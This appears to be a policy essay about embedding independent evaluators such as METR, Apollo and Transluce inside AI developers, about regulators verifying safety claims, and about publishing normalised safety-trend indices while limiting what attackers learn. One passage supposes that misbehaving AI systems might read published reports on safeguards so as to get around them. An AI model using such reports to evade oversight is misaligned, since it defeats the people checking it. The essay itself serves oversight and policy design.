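An evaluator with access to raw records could look for evidence that nobody had chosen as an indicator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

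Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. The company concedes the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which also pays for Accenture's evaluation work.

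OpenAI's arrangements are shorter and narrower. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

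Slow decline is especially hard to detect in a short engagement, because an evaluator may see only one release in six weeks. To judge a trend, the evaluator needs either the earlier records and permission to re-run older models, or regular visits to repeat the same measurements. A contract for two weeks of work every quarter could reveal more about a trend than a single eight-week visit.

Regulators can check claims that the public must take on trust. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes an approach in California where companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. To verify trend data, regulators might only need to ask for the raw counts behind a few randomly chosen readings.

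### Can developers publish a trend safely?

Some details are dangerous to publish. An account of how attackers get past a filter would help other attackers, and Delaney and colleagues point out that misbehaving AI systems might also read what a company reports about its safeguards. They want companies to send information about defences against malicious employees only to regulators, in a separate annex.

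Reporting a trend requires much less detail. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised figures where exact ones would reveal too much. For example, a developer could publish an index in which release 1 is 100 and release 5 is 144. Readers would learn that hidden mistakes had increased by 44%, but not what the test contained.

Criminals might learn even from an index that a filter had weakened. In that case the developer could delay publication until it had fixed the problem, up to a limit of, say, 90 days. Without a limit, a developer that never fixed the problem would never have to publish the figures. The regulator and the evaluator would see them immediately.

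### The penalty for candour

If only honest developers report declines, customers and journalists may conclude that those developers are the least safe. Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation among the main obstacles to reporting, and warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. That deterrent effect is the most serious objection to publishing trends, because a scheme that discourages measurement would be worse than one that reports only whether each indicator is within its threshold.

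They propose several remedies:

- **Anonymous reports:** other developers and experts would learn about a problem without learning whose it was.
- **Reciprocity:** only developers that contribute information would receive it from others.
- **Safe harbours:** the law would protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting.
- **Deposits:** developers would pay money in advance and get it back gradually as they reported in good faith.

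Anonymous reporting is unlikely to work well for trends, because so few companies build the most capable models that a series with five release dates would identify the developer. Reciprocal sharing is more promising for knowledge about attacks, though a leading developer may feel it has little to learn. A safe harbour could help a great deal if it covered what a company admits in its report but not the harm its model causes.

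Requiring every large developer to publish the same few indicators would do more, because none could then avoid embarrassment by staying silent. Delaney and colleagues want companies to explain why they leave out any of the recommended evidence, so that readers can tell deliberate omissions from accidental ones. A public table could list "not measured" beside any company that didn't run a test.

Reporting intervals also protects candid developers. Suppose a rival runs only 200 episodes of the hidden-mistakes test, finds no failures and advertises a rate of 0%. The 95% interval for that result extends to about 1.9%, slightly above the 1.77% upper limit of the candid developer's interval. The rival's model may be safer, but the test doesn't show that it is.

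The fairest comparison would come from one evaluator running the same sealed test at every company. Charnock and colleagues note that METR has already published a risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Repeating such an assessment every six months, with the same items and the same older models for reference, would make the results comparable between companies and over time. This would depend on every company continuing to give METR access, and the company whose results were getting worse would have the most reason to stop.
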